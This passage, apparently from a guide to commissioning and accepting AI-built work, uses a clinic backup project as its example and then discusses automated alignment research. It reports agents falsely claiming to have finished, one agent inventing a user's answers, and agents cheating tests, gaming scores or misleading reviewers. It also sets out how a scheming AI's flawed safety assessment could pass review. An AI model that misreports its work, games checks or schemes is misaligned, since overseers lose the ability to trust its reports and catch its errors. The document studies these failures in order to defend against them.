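which is lowest when s = √(2c/h). Suppose h is 5%, which is within the 3% to 6% that Cuadron and Gupta report for each request. If a trial costs half as much as a piece of work, the best stage has four or five pieces. A trial that costs four times as much only doubles that length. AI builders can redo work cheaply, while an afternoon of the receptionists' time costs the same whoever the builder is, so stages can be longer with an AI builder than with a contractor.

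The formula assumes that each trial finds every mistake, which isn't true of faults that appear only when the parts are joined. In tests of combined features, such faults tended to cause more failures in larger projects. In BOBA-Bench, when the first failure in a chain of requests broke earlier work, that work came from at least five requests back in 35% of cases. After each new stage, the author should therefore repeat the trials of all earlier stages, not just the latest, and should reserve the final stage for the whole system. If repeating the trials takes too long, having fewer stages is better than skipping the repeats.

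### Deciding beforehand what stops the work

Once a project has spent money and time, another repair usually looks less wasteful than stopping. Maurice Heumann's attempt to save his agents' first month of work on the game is an example. A limit is easier to set before anyone has a reason to exceed it.

The repair experiments suggest that the limit on repair attempts can be low. When Cuadron and Gupta repeatedly told GPT-5.6 only that verification had failed, it had repaired 30% of its mistakes after one round, 48% after four and 54% after eight. The mistakes it repaired took a median of 16.5 calls to the model, while those it never repaired took a median of 78. For a small commission, a reasonable rule is to allow two repairs of the same fault, each with a description of what went wrong, and then stop. These experiments don't show that two is the best number, and a contractor who can explain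 what is causing the delay may deserve a third attempt.

Stopping doesn't have to end the project. The manager can have another builder or an expert look at the fault, or drop the requirement if it turns out to be unreasonable. The builder should keep a copy of every version that passed its trials, so that work can resume from one of them if a repair does more harm than good.

### Three stages for the clinic

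The manager divides the backup into three stages and uses only invented appointments in all of them:

| Stage | What the builder delivers | What the clinic tries | When work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One encrypted copy of a calendar, stored outside the clinic | With the main computer off, a receptionist restores 50 appointments on a spare computer, moves one, and checks that no reminders go out | The appointment program can't load the copy after two repairs |
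| 2 | Nightly copies, the 30-day history, the nightly test and the morning message | Staff look up yesterday's calendar, stop the job one evening and read the next morning's message, then repeat the first trial | The same trial still fails after two repairs |
| 3 | The whole system on the clinic's own computers | Staff rehearse a breakdown against the clock and repeat the earlier trials, and the security expert lists everyone who can read a copy | Staff still need more than four hours after two repairs, or the builder can't shut out somebody who is not on the manager's list |

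Encryption is in the first stage because every later part has to read or write the encrypted files. Adding it at the end could break a restore that had worked for weeks.

Before the second stage, the manager asks where the builder would depart from the written requirements. The builder assumes the clinic is closed on weekends and suggests skipping the nightly test before them. But the clinic opens on Saturdays, which nobody had told the builder, so the manager keeps the requirement and adds the opening hours to the table of assumptions.

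Repeating the first trial takes perhaps an hour, and it can catch a fault that appears only when the two stages are combined. In the first stage, the appointment program sends no reminders after a restore until a receptionist has checked the calendar. The second stage's nightly test also restores a calendar, but no receptionist is there at three in the morning, so the test never finishes. The builder might solve this by removing the wait. The nightly test would then finish, but after a real breakdown, patients would get reminders for appointments they had cancelled. A receptionist repeating the first trial would see a reminder go out before anyone had checked the calendar.

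The manager saves the held-out tests for the end because using them repeatedly in earlier stages would make them less reliable. The manager also keeps real appointments out of the system until the third stage has passed and the security expert has finished.

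## Accepting or refusing the delivery

After the third stage, the builder tells the clinic manager that the backup is finished and meets every requirement. The manager now has to decide whether the clinic can rely on the backup. The builder's message is weak evidence that it can, even if the builder is honest.

### What the word "finished" is worth

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, measured how often AI agents are wrong when they say they have finished. They gave seven models the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to produce files and other results. Each agent saw the task, its workspace and written instructions for the tools, and decided when to stop. The benchmark's tests ran only after the agent stopped, and the agent never saw them.

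All seven models claimed success much more often than they achieved it. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 28.7 percentage points, and largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 37.9. On average, the models passed 61.1% of the tasks and wrongly claimed to have finished another 32.8%. If every successful run also ended in a claim of success, about 65% of the claims were correct.

The agents carried out between 79.6% and 86.4% of the 509 separate instructions that an AI model extracted from the materials. But missing a single instruction can make a task fail.

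There is reason for some caution about the exact figures. According to the paper, every unaided run ended in a claim of completion, so the gap should equal the failure rate, but it does for only three of the seven models. For two other systems in the paper, the rates of passing runs and wrongly accepted runs add up to more than 100%, which the paper's definitions don't allow.

The figure from real use is much lower. In 2026, researchers examined 8,600 recorded sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in 1.8% of the sessions from a public collection. An AI model searched each transcript for statements that made the work seem better, or better tested, than the agent's own evidence supported. A second model then challenged every severe finding. In one severe case, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The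 agent invented the answers and saved them as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although it could not log in to see the menu.

The two rates differ so much mainly because they count different things. Li and colleagues counted every wrong claim, including those the agent had good reason to believe. The 1.8% covers only cases that were blatant or had serious consequences, and the researchers told the judging model not to treat honest mistakes as severe.

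The researchers also looked for faults in different ways. Hidden tests can reveal a fault that nobody noticed, which a transcript usually can't. Even misleading omissions were hard to find in the transcripts, because the judging model had to search a whole session for something the agent had failed to do. Benchmark tasks may also be harder than everyday requests, and in a real session the user can correct the agent as it works.

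Most wrong claims are therefore probably mistakes, and an author won't discover them by judging whether the builder seems trustworthy. The author can learn more by going through the message one claim at a time and asking what the builder did to check it. If the builder writes that the nightly copies work, the manager can ask when somebody last restored one. In a good answer, the builder also says what they could not check. The manager learns what to try from "I had no computer like your spare one" but not from "let me know if you have any problems".

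### Disabling the part that was ordered

A builder's message can also mislead when every item in it exists. In the experiment with the data table, one agent running on GPT-5.5 reported that it had built library services for selecting rows, sorting and sizing columns. The files were there, but the demonstration page never used them. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the library and watching for a difference:

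1. Choose one function, such as resizing columns, and find the library code that stores the column widths.
2. Run the tests for that function.
3. Replace the inside of that code with an instruction to do nothing. Leave its name and inputs unchanged so that the program still builds.
4. Run the same tests again.

On GPT's delivery, all 29 resizing tests passed both before and after the change, so the library code had no effect on the result. One of Claude's deliveries also passed all 29 tests before the change, but failed 12 of them afterwards. Ma and colleagues repeated the procedure on every library part they had identified as unused from reading the code. Disabling any of these 12 parts changed no test results, while disabling any of three other parts, chosen for comparison, caused failures.

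The comparison was necessary because an unchanged result could mean either that the part is unused or that the tests do not depend on it. Claude's 12 failures showed that the resizing tests could detect a disabled library, so GPT's unchanged score meant that its library was unused. The 17 tests that still passed on Claude's delivery are little evidence that its resizing code works, since they passed without it.

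An author who can't read code can apply the same idea by removing something the delivery is supposed to need. The clinic's backup should be unreadable without its key, so a receptionist can try to restore a copy without it. If the calendar appears, the encryption isn't protecting anything. The manager can also have someone temporarily move the copies out of the outside storage and then try a restore. If this still works, the calendar must have come from somewhere else, such as a file that an earlier trial left on the spare computer. Both tests should use spare copies, so that a mistake can't destroy the only backup, and both need an ordinary restore for comparison, because a restore that never works would also fail without the key.

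### Using the delivery

A rule can appear to work when someone reads the code but have no effect when the program runs. In *A2Z GameSpec-Bench*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build computer games from 100 long design documents. One design, Siege Deck 2D, limited the number of cards in a player's deck. An AI evaluator read the game's code and gave the rule full credit. In play, the player received a reward and no card was removed, although the rule required a removal.

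The researchers turned each design into a fixed list of requirements, averaging 69 rules about what should happen and 32 conditions that should always be true. The builders didn't see this list. To check each game, AI evaluators read its code, replayed prepared sequences of key presses and mouse clicks, and wrote programs that played it and reacted to events. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 77 out of 100, although almost 99% of its games passed the checks for starting and running.

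Playing confirmed 76.8% of the rules that received full credit in the code. The others either failed in play or remained undecided. Reading the code also missed some rules that worked, since 25.7% of the rules with no credit succeeded in play. Some of these disagreements may be the evaluators' mistakes. A stronger model that judged the same recordings of play agreed with the usual evaluator about 90% of the time.

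Ordinary use left many rules untested. In a smaller comparison of 86 rules from 50 games, normal play produced a verdict on 40.5% of the rules, and a second round raised this to 41%. When the researchers instead followed the first round by starting the game in a situation where the untested rule should apply, the share rose to 48.5%.

The clinic could use the system for months without trouble and learn just as little about how it would handle a disk failure. Staff see the appointment program every day, but they need a backup only after something has gone wrong. The manager learns more by switching off the main computer for one afternoon than by seeing green status lights for another month.

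### What an expert's refusal adds

Even a delivery that passes its tests and works in use can have faults that only an expert would notice. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people responsible for the software. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 changes written by AI agents for three open-source projects, which The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* identifies as scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change and, if not, whether the main reason was that it failed to do its job, broke other code or was of poor quality.

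The maintainers would have refused about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divides each approval rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%.

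The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human changes. By the usual statistical approximation, the true approval rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the same model's score between 42% and 62%. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are equally inconsistent in judging human and AI work.

The study can't show how good current AI builders are, because its agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025 and newer models have replaced them. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a refusal, although human contributors normally do. The study still shows that experts look for things the tests omit, though a single expert's refusal is weak evidence.

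An author should ask why an expert would refuse the delivery. If the security expert objects that a former technician can still open the files, the delivery violates a requirement. If the objection is that the code is untidy, the backup may work today but cost more to repair next year. The manager can accept that cost, but should know about it before deciding.

The manager can also use work known to be acceptable, as METR did. Before reviewing the clinic's backup, the security expert could assess the description of a similar system that another clinic has used and had inspected. If the expert rejects both, the reason may be a real weakness in both or standards that no small clinic can meet, and the manager can ask which.

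### When the delivery persuades

The author's own impression of the delivery is also an acceptance check, and a builder can learn to pass it. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training language models on human approval made evaluators accept more wrong answers. Such training rewards wrong answers that look correct as well as correct ones. As the wrong answers become more convincing, an evaluator's approval becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

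The models in that experiment are long out of date, so an author can't use its results to estimate how often a current model would mislead them. Later work shows that convincing but false signs of success still occur. The agent that invented its user's 16 answers presented them in a neat summary of decisions. The user realised something was wrong only because they couldn't remember being asked. This case doesn't show whether training on approval caused the behaviour.

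A delivery can also be convincing when nobody tried to make it so. In one of the games that Lee and colleagues examined, running out of oxygen was supposed to reduce the player's hull strength to zero. Three versions of the game showed the same screen with a message that the player had drowned, but in two of them the hull was still at 100. Anyone who judged by the screen would have accepted all three.

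Someone who checks each requirement separately is less influenced by appearances. Lee and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback on 50 large games built by GPT-5.6 Sol. One came from a reviewer who read the design and the code directly. The other was based on the fixed list of requirements and included results from playing the game. After two rounds of revision, the average score was 67.0 with the reviewer's feedback and 74.3 with the list-based feedback. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of using the list and playing the game.

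The manager can guard against persuasion by writing down the expected result of each trial before reading the builder's message. A receptionist who hasn't read the message can then carry out the trial. A missing appointment is harder to overlook when its name and time are already on paper. If the builder explains why a wrong result is acceptable, the manager should record the wrong result before considering the explanation.

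### Evidence for each part of the goal

Before the final decision, the author returns to the sorting of the goal by who can judge it. Each kind of part needs different evidence:

| How the author can judge the part | Evidence needed for acceptance | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| By using the delivery | Staff bring about the real situation and get the result they wrote down beforehand | Send the work back |
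| By asking an outside expert | Someone with no stake in the sale gives specific findings, and the author watches at least one test | Ask another expert, or treat the part as one that nobody can judge |
| Late or rarely | Someone causes the event on purpose, and the author sets a date for repeating the trial | Accept only for a trial period |
| Not at all for now | None exists | Limit the use, keep the old system, insure or refuse |

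The builder shouldn't decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Li and colleagues built SpecHarness on this principle. The agent can ask to finish, but a separate program decides whether the work meets every requirement the program can check. With this system, the share of tasks with a wrongly accepted result fell from 32.8% to 12.8% on average, while the share of tasks passed rose from 61.1% to 73.1%. The agents also received feedback and could make repairs, so the gain can't all come from taking the decision away from them.

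SpecHarness treats a requirement as binding only if a reliable check exists for it, and otherwise leaves it as advice. Li and colleagues tested each proposed check before using it. To qualify, a check had to accept good results, reject deliberate violations, and respond properly when a file was missing or the checking program failed. Of 278 proposed checks, 250 qualified.

Without this trial of the checks, wrong acceptances fell slightly, from 6.9% to 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But of the tasks that the agent had solved without SpecHarness, the share that it still solved also fell, from 96.8% to 90.3%. Unreliable checks can make an author feel safer while leading them to refuse good deliveries.

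When a check fails, the manager should examine both the delivery and the check. If the restored calendar lists a doctor as "Dr Lee" and the exported list has "Lee, Dr", the comparison may be at fault. The manager should ask whether the difference would matter to a receptionist and, if not, correct the check before running it again.

Evidence also goes out of date. In 248 trials, Li and colleagues changed something that an earlier result depended on, such as a file or a setting. When the system had no rule for cancelling old results, every change left an outdated pass that still counted towards acceptance. With such a rule, the system cancelled all 595 affected results and restored 570 of them after new checks.

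The clinic needs a similar rule. An update to the appointment program should invalidate the results of the restore and warning trials. A change of staff should invalidate the approval of the access list, and a move to a different storage company should invalidate almost everything. Otherwise, the manager could cite a successful trial from January even though the system changed in March.

### What to do about parts nobody can judge

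For some parts, the author has to decide without evidence that they work. Let q be the probability that the delivery fails, V the gain if it works, and L the loss if the author relies on it and it fails, both compared with refusing it. Accepting is worthwhile on average when

(1 − q)V > qL

If the author knows only that the builder has claimed success and that a third of such claims are wrong, accepting makes sense only if the possible loss is less than twice the gain. A third is close to the SkillsBench average, but the rate for a backup could be quite different. For a leak, the manager can't estimate the chance that the claim is wrong, and has to reduce the possible loss instead.

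The author can **limit the use** of the delivery so that it can do less damage. Besides leaving out the reasons for appointments, the manager can have the system delete copies after 30 days, so that a leak would expose fewer old records. Limits also make the system less useful, so they should apply first to information the clinic can do without.

**Keep the old system running.** If the new system fails, the old one limits the loss. This is useful for failures that prevent work, but it can't undo a leak. The author also has to decide when to switch the old system off. After 90 good nights in a row, a fault that strikes at random on more than about 3% of nights is unlikely, because

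0.97⁹⁰ ≈ 0.06

The calculation doesn't apply to a fault that appears only after an update. If the appointment program gets one update a year, the clinic should keep its old precautions until staff have repeated the trials after that update, however many nights have passed without a problem.

Insurance can pay for repairs, lost working time and letters to patients, but it can't make leaked information private again. Before relying on it, the manager should ask whether the policy covers a leak that happened years before anyone discovered it, and which precautions the insurer requires.

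Refusing the delivery is right when the possible harm is too great to bear and none of the other measures can reduce it enough. The author can refuse one part and accept the rest. Refusing everything also carries a risk, since a clinic without a backup remains exposed to the disk failure that made the manager want one.

### The clinic's decision

The third stage has ended well. In the timed rehearsal, staff restored the invented calendar in three hours and ten minutes. The security expert found that one former technician could still open the copies, so the builder removed the technician's access and the expert checked the list again. The manager watched a receptionist's account fail to open a file. A restore without the key also failed, as it should have.

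The manager now lets the system copy the real calendar and runs the held-out tests. The restored appointments match the exported list in both directions. Staff find a deleted appointment from 19 days earlier, and the invented patient gets no reminder.

The last test fails. The manager has someone remove the backup job's permission to read the bookings, but the next morning's message still reports that everything is fine. The nightly test had found no readable new copy, so it had restored the previous night's. Comparing that copy with the receptionists' list should have exposed the problem, but the builder had allowed up to five mismatches because patients book online during the night.

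The manager refuses the delivery at this point, although every other result is good. The clinic's first backup failed in the same way: it sent a reassuring signal every morning, but the file contained no bookings. If the warning fails silently, all the other successes could be worthless after the next update.

The builder changes the test so that it accepts only a copy made that night and compares it with a list exported at the same moment. Since the builder now knows the original test, the manager repeats it but also tries a new variation, removing access to just one doctor's bookings. The morning message reports a failure both times. The earlier restore trial still works after the repair, so the manager makes these decisions:

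| Part of the goal | Remaining doubt | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic works again within four hours | Whether this will still be true after the next update | Accept for a trial period that ends when staff have repeated the rehearsal after the update |
| It loses at most one day of bookings | Rare faults and changes to the clinic's systems | Accept, with new trials after each update |
| Nothing leaks | Flaws in the storage software that nobody has discovered | Accept for names, times and interpreter notes, and refuse to include the reasons for appointments |

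During the trial period, the receptionists keep printing the next day's appointments every evening. This takes a few minutes and gives the clinic a schedule to work from for one day if a restore fails. The manager also withholds part of the builder's payment, as the contract allows, until the trials after the update have succeeded.

The decision about leaks depends most on the manager's own judgement. The expert found no open access, but the storage software could have an unknown flaw. A leak of names and times would still harm patients, and the manager buys insurance for the costs. Refusing the whole backup would protect those details from one possible leak, but a disk failure could then wipe out months of bookings. The case for backing up the reasons for appointments is weaker, because they could reveal an illness and staff don't need them to reopen the clinic within four hours.

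## Commissioning research that nobody can yet check

The clinic manager could hire a security expert and exclude from the backup the data that would do the most harm if leaked. Sometimes, though, no expert can judge the result. AI companies, for example, want AI systems to work out how to make more capable AI systems safe. Nobody has solved that problem for systems much more capable than people, so reviewers have no known solution to compare the work with.

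### A specification for a safety assessment

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) describes what such a commission would have to deliver. In the plan it examines, AI agents and human researchers study the next generation of AI before its release and produce an "overall safety assessment". This estimates the probability that the new system is not covertly and strategically pursuing an objective of its own ("scheming"). If the risk looks low enough, the developer releases the system, which then helps to assess its successor.

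The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated. Calibrated means that of all the systems given a 1% risk, about one in a hundred is in fact scheming. A developer might write these requirements:

- the assessment estimates the risk of scheming and explains the evidence;
- the new system passes a set of tests for honesty and dangerous behaviour;
- independent reviewers find no serious error in the assessment;
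- the estimated risk is below 1%.

An assessment could meet all four requirements even though the new system is scheming. The tests show only how the system behaves when tested, and reviewers find only the errors they can recognise. The wording of the requirements looks complete until somebody thinks of a case it wrongly allows, as with the formal specification that accepted an empty list.

None of the four requirements covers calibration, and adding one would not help much. Suppose that every assessment gives a risk of 1% but the real risk is 10% each time. The probability that 20 generations in a row turn out not to be scheming is still

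0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

compared with 0.82 if the assessments are right. A long run without trouble is therefore only moderate evidence, and the developer can collect it only by releasing systems that may be dangerous.

### How a convincing error could survive review

Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that has failed but looks successful. They assume that the research agents are not scheming or sabotaging the work, and they set aside the case in which the research fails and everyone knows it.

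Much of this research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a test result implies about behaviour outside the test. Scientists have often made lasting mistakes of this sort. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments and, later, Einstein's theory. Physicists could recover from such errors because the errors could do little harm before somebody corrected them. But an error in a safety assessment may become apparent only after the developer has released a dangerous system.

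Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the file's purpose to the model under test. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review carefully, and a solution for very capable systems may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

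Errors can also be correlated, because agents with the same training tend to share assumptions. The overall conclusion can then be wrong even if every paper is right about its own uncertainty. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is scheming, and ten papers all report reassuring results. A safe system always produces such a result, while a scheming one does so a third of the time. If the papers are independent, the chance that the system is scheming falls to about 1 in 236,000.

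Now suppose that all ten rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, that the theory has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false the results are reassuring whatever the system is like. The chance of scheming is then

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 2.4%

or about 1 in 41. (The formula leaves out the tiny chance that a scheming system passes all ten when the theory is true.) A hundred more papers based on the same theory would not lower it. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows all the assumptions that a body of research shares. Picking out a few key papers makes the sum simpler, but then the developer has to trust whoever picks them.

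Most of this case rests on argument rather than measurement:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| AI systems present faulty work as sound | Measured by AI companies. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples |
| People judge hard research unreliably | Examples from the history of science |
| Reviewers will miss more errors in AI research than in human research | Argued |
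| Ignoring shared assumptions makes an assessment too confident | Follows from probability theory, but nobody has measured the size of the effect |
| Developers can't learn safely from failures | Argued |

The measured figures support only the first step. They also come from cases where someone caught the model, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. Their argument depends heavily on how often reviewers miss errors in AI research compared with human research of the same difficulty, but no study they cite makes that comparison.

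### Reasons to expect that checking will work

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, is more hopeful about reviewers. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), he claimed that research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. AI systems can make checking easier still. Someone who would never have found a bug in a large program can often confirm it once an AI reviewer points to the faulty line and to an input that triggers it. Leike proposes training AI systems on work people can check, using those systems to help people check harder work, and repeating the process from there. In an early experiment, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read a language model's critiques, though he described the effect as subtle.

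Leike himself raised the main objection to his plan, that AI systems would have an incentive to make proposals that look good but hide a fundamental flaw. He answered that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people with good ideas could not convince anyone else, and everybody would have to arrive at the same ideas alone. Kosoy made much the same point against Wentworth. The argument is good, but research that is easier to evaluate than to produce may still be too hard for people to evaluate. Leike's plan depends on people being able to confirm any serious flaw once it has been pointed out, and on their knowing when to trust the assistant that looks for flaws.

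Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, notes another difference between human and AI proposals. A researcher who reviews a colleague's work usually has good reason to think that the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith calls judging work by how it was produced process-focused evaluation, and judging the work itself output-focused evaluation. The less a reviewer knows about the process, the more the reviewer has to rely on the output.

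Carlsmith does not expect all alignment research to be equally hard to evaluate. He sorts research by how people can judge it:

- In "number-go-up" research, the question is whether some exact measure has improved.
- In "normal science", people can compare ideas with experiments or check them by formal methods, as in mathematics.
- In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue about it, as in much of philosophy.

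Whether research counts as conceptual here doesn't depend on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because people could test its predictions. In alignment, an experiment on whether a model hides its reasoning is normal science, while an overall safety strategy is mostly conceptual. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a fairly weak one of judging conceptual research.

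He therefore proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve the methods for checking the rest. For instance, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce its latest results with the help of an AI system that has never seen them. If they succeed, the method lets people get correct research from a system whose work they could not have judged unaided. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people notice them.

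This route assumes that methods which work on questions with known answers will also work where no answer is known. It also assumes that the systems do not scheme, since a scheming system could behave well in these experiments. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that an AI researcher as good as the best human experts can be built without major conceptual advances, but he doesn't claim to have shown it. Even the testable research requires judgement, because a well-run experiment may still measure the wrong thing. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent testing for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the test and how to read the results.

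In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025), Joshua Clymer suggests training research agents to deserve trust on work that nobody can check. People would grade how an agent reasons, for example whether it changes its mind when the evidence changes and whether it identifies important uncertainties, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. The graders would get questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loans affect university enrolment, so that agents don't learn to agree with them. The developers would then test the agents on discoveries made after the agents' training data ends.

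Clymer expects the agents' abilities to carry over to harder work, because agents whose abilities don't carry over are not yet catastrophically dangerous. Whether they will keep reporting their findings honestly is an open question. He thinks they will if they are not seriously misaligned at the start and can keep themselves and one another that way as the work gets harder. That assumption contains much of the problem the agents are supposed to solve. Graders also see only whether the reasoning looks careful. A commenter on his post explained that critics use "slop" to mean work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. Clymer replied that agents that really try to improve their work will find such faults to the extent that people can. This may well be true, but it doesn't address the faults that people can't find.

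### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports strong results on research where the goal is to raise a score. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced ten known faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

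The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the training had covered:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined these shares across benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes the root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore gained nothing from a trick that worked on only some of the benchmarks. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark secret.

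The best-scoring method improved the result on the secret benchmark for all ten faults. Selected methods also worked on larger models and reduced the faults in almost all of a separate set of simulated conversations. When agents optimised for one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which is a good reason to use several different checks. The faults did not disappear, and in two comparisons on sycophancy the complete set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

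For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to write down their own method. The best automated method beat the best human one every time, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not try out and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck.

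The researchers excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for its fault. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the reviewer and the agents ran on the same model and may share blind spots.

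The team also tried something closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on simulated conversations that test for the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this test, so the 65% is weaker evidence than a score on a secret test would be.

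Chen and colleagues state that their benchmarks only approximate behaviour in real use, and that they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training. Anthropic's blog post on the project is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title describes the results better, because it leaves out "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. In an earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also reported that agents outperformed human researchers. The agents had to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and they were again scored on their results.

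### Two questions without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

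One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its internal numbers. The agent had to deliver a method, evidence about whether the traits are independent, and at least one test on behaviour it had not trained for. A paper can contain all three and still be poor research, because the specification can't define which traits are worth studying or how much evidence is enough. The other question was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate in use, but not when the data change harmlessly.

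Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing rented computers and running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas were much like those of the human researchers. But they dropped the ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few warning signals without success and concluded that no signal from inside the model could help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

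The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This partly fits Leike's view, since the reviewer noticed faults that the agents writing the papers could not repair. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one or would have rejected any paper it was given.

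Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and they reported negative results. The task required a paper and gave the agents no way to report finding no answer, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative conclusion. An author who commissions research should accept a report of "no result" for the same reason that a builder needs a way to report an impossible requirement.

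### What the two studies can support

Both main experiments used the same model, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. But the studies differed in several other respects:

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a named fault in a given model | Answer an open research question |
| Feedback during the work | A score after each short training run | Written reviews by AI systems |
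| Attempts | Roughly 150 scored methods for a fault | One paper for each question |
| Standard for success | Better than the untrained model | Good enough for a leading conference |
| Result | Improvement on the secret benchmark for all ten faults | Both papers rejected |

One would expect this contrast if agents progress well when a score shows them which changes help, and poorly when they have to judge that themselves. The lower standard and the many attempts could account for some of it. Nobody asked conference reviewers to judge the winning methods in the first column, and the agents in the second column could not have 150 scored attempts because no score existed.

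Two rejections are also weak evidence of how often agents fail. If agents wrote acceptable papers half the time, two independent attempts would both fail 25% of the time. Even at a 77% success rate, both would fail in about one in 20 such experiments. Before the study, the median estimate among twelve of its collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, and at that rate two failures are about as likely as not. The reviews are more informative than the count, since neither paper came close to acceptance and the experts explained why. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software showed similar weaknesses, but it repeated one of the two questions.

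The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had answered the questions in their own way. Some of the organisers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and one of them had co-written one of the original papers. Chen and colleagues worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the company has an interest in automated alignment research. Neither group's interests make its results wrong, but outsiders should repeat both studies, preferably with newer models.

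Neither study tests the central claim of Bowkis and colleagues. Their concern is wrong research that convinces experts, and the rejected papers convinced nobody. If agents improve until their papers no longer look bad, the research may be better or its mistakes may be better hidden, and experts' approval alone won't be enough to tell which.

### Asking for results that someone can test

A developer can make part of such a commission easier to check by asking for evidence that the new system is dangerous. One example that others can reproduce may be enough to show this, whereas a claim that the system is safe covers every situation it may meet. The developer can therefore ask the agents to find cases in which the system deceives its users or escapes its controls, just as the clinic manager asked advisers for bad results instead of a general opinion. Carlsmith also counts evidence of danger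 among the most useful products of automated research, even if the larger plan fails. Finding no such case is weaker evidence, because the agents may have looked in the wrong places.

The specification can require the reassuring part of the assessment to list the assumptions behind each result. Ten papers that depend on the same theory should then count as roughly one paper until somebody tests that theory in another way.

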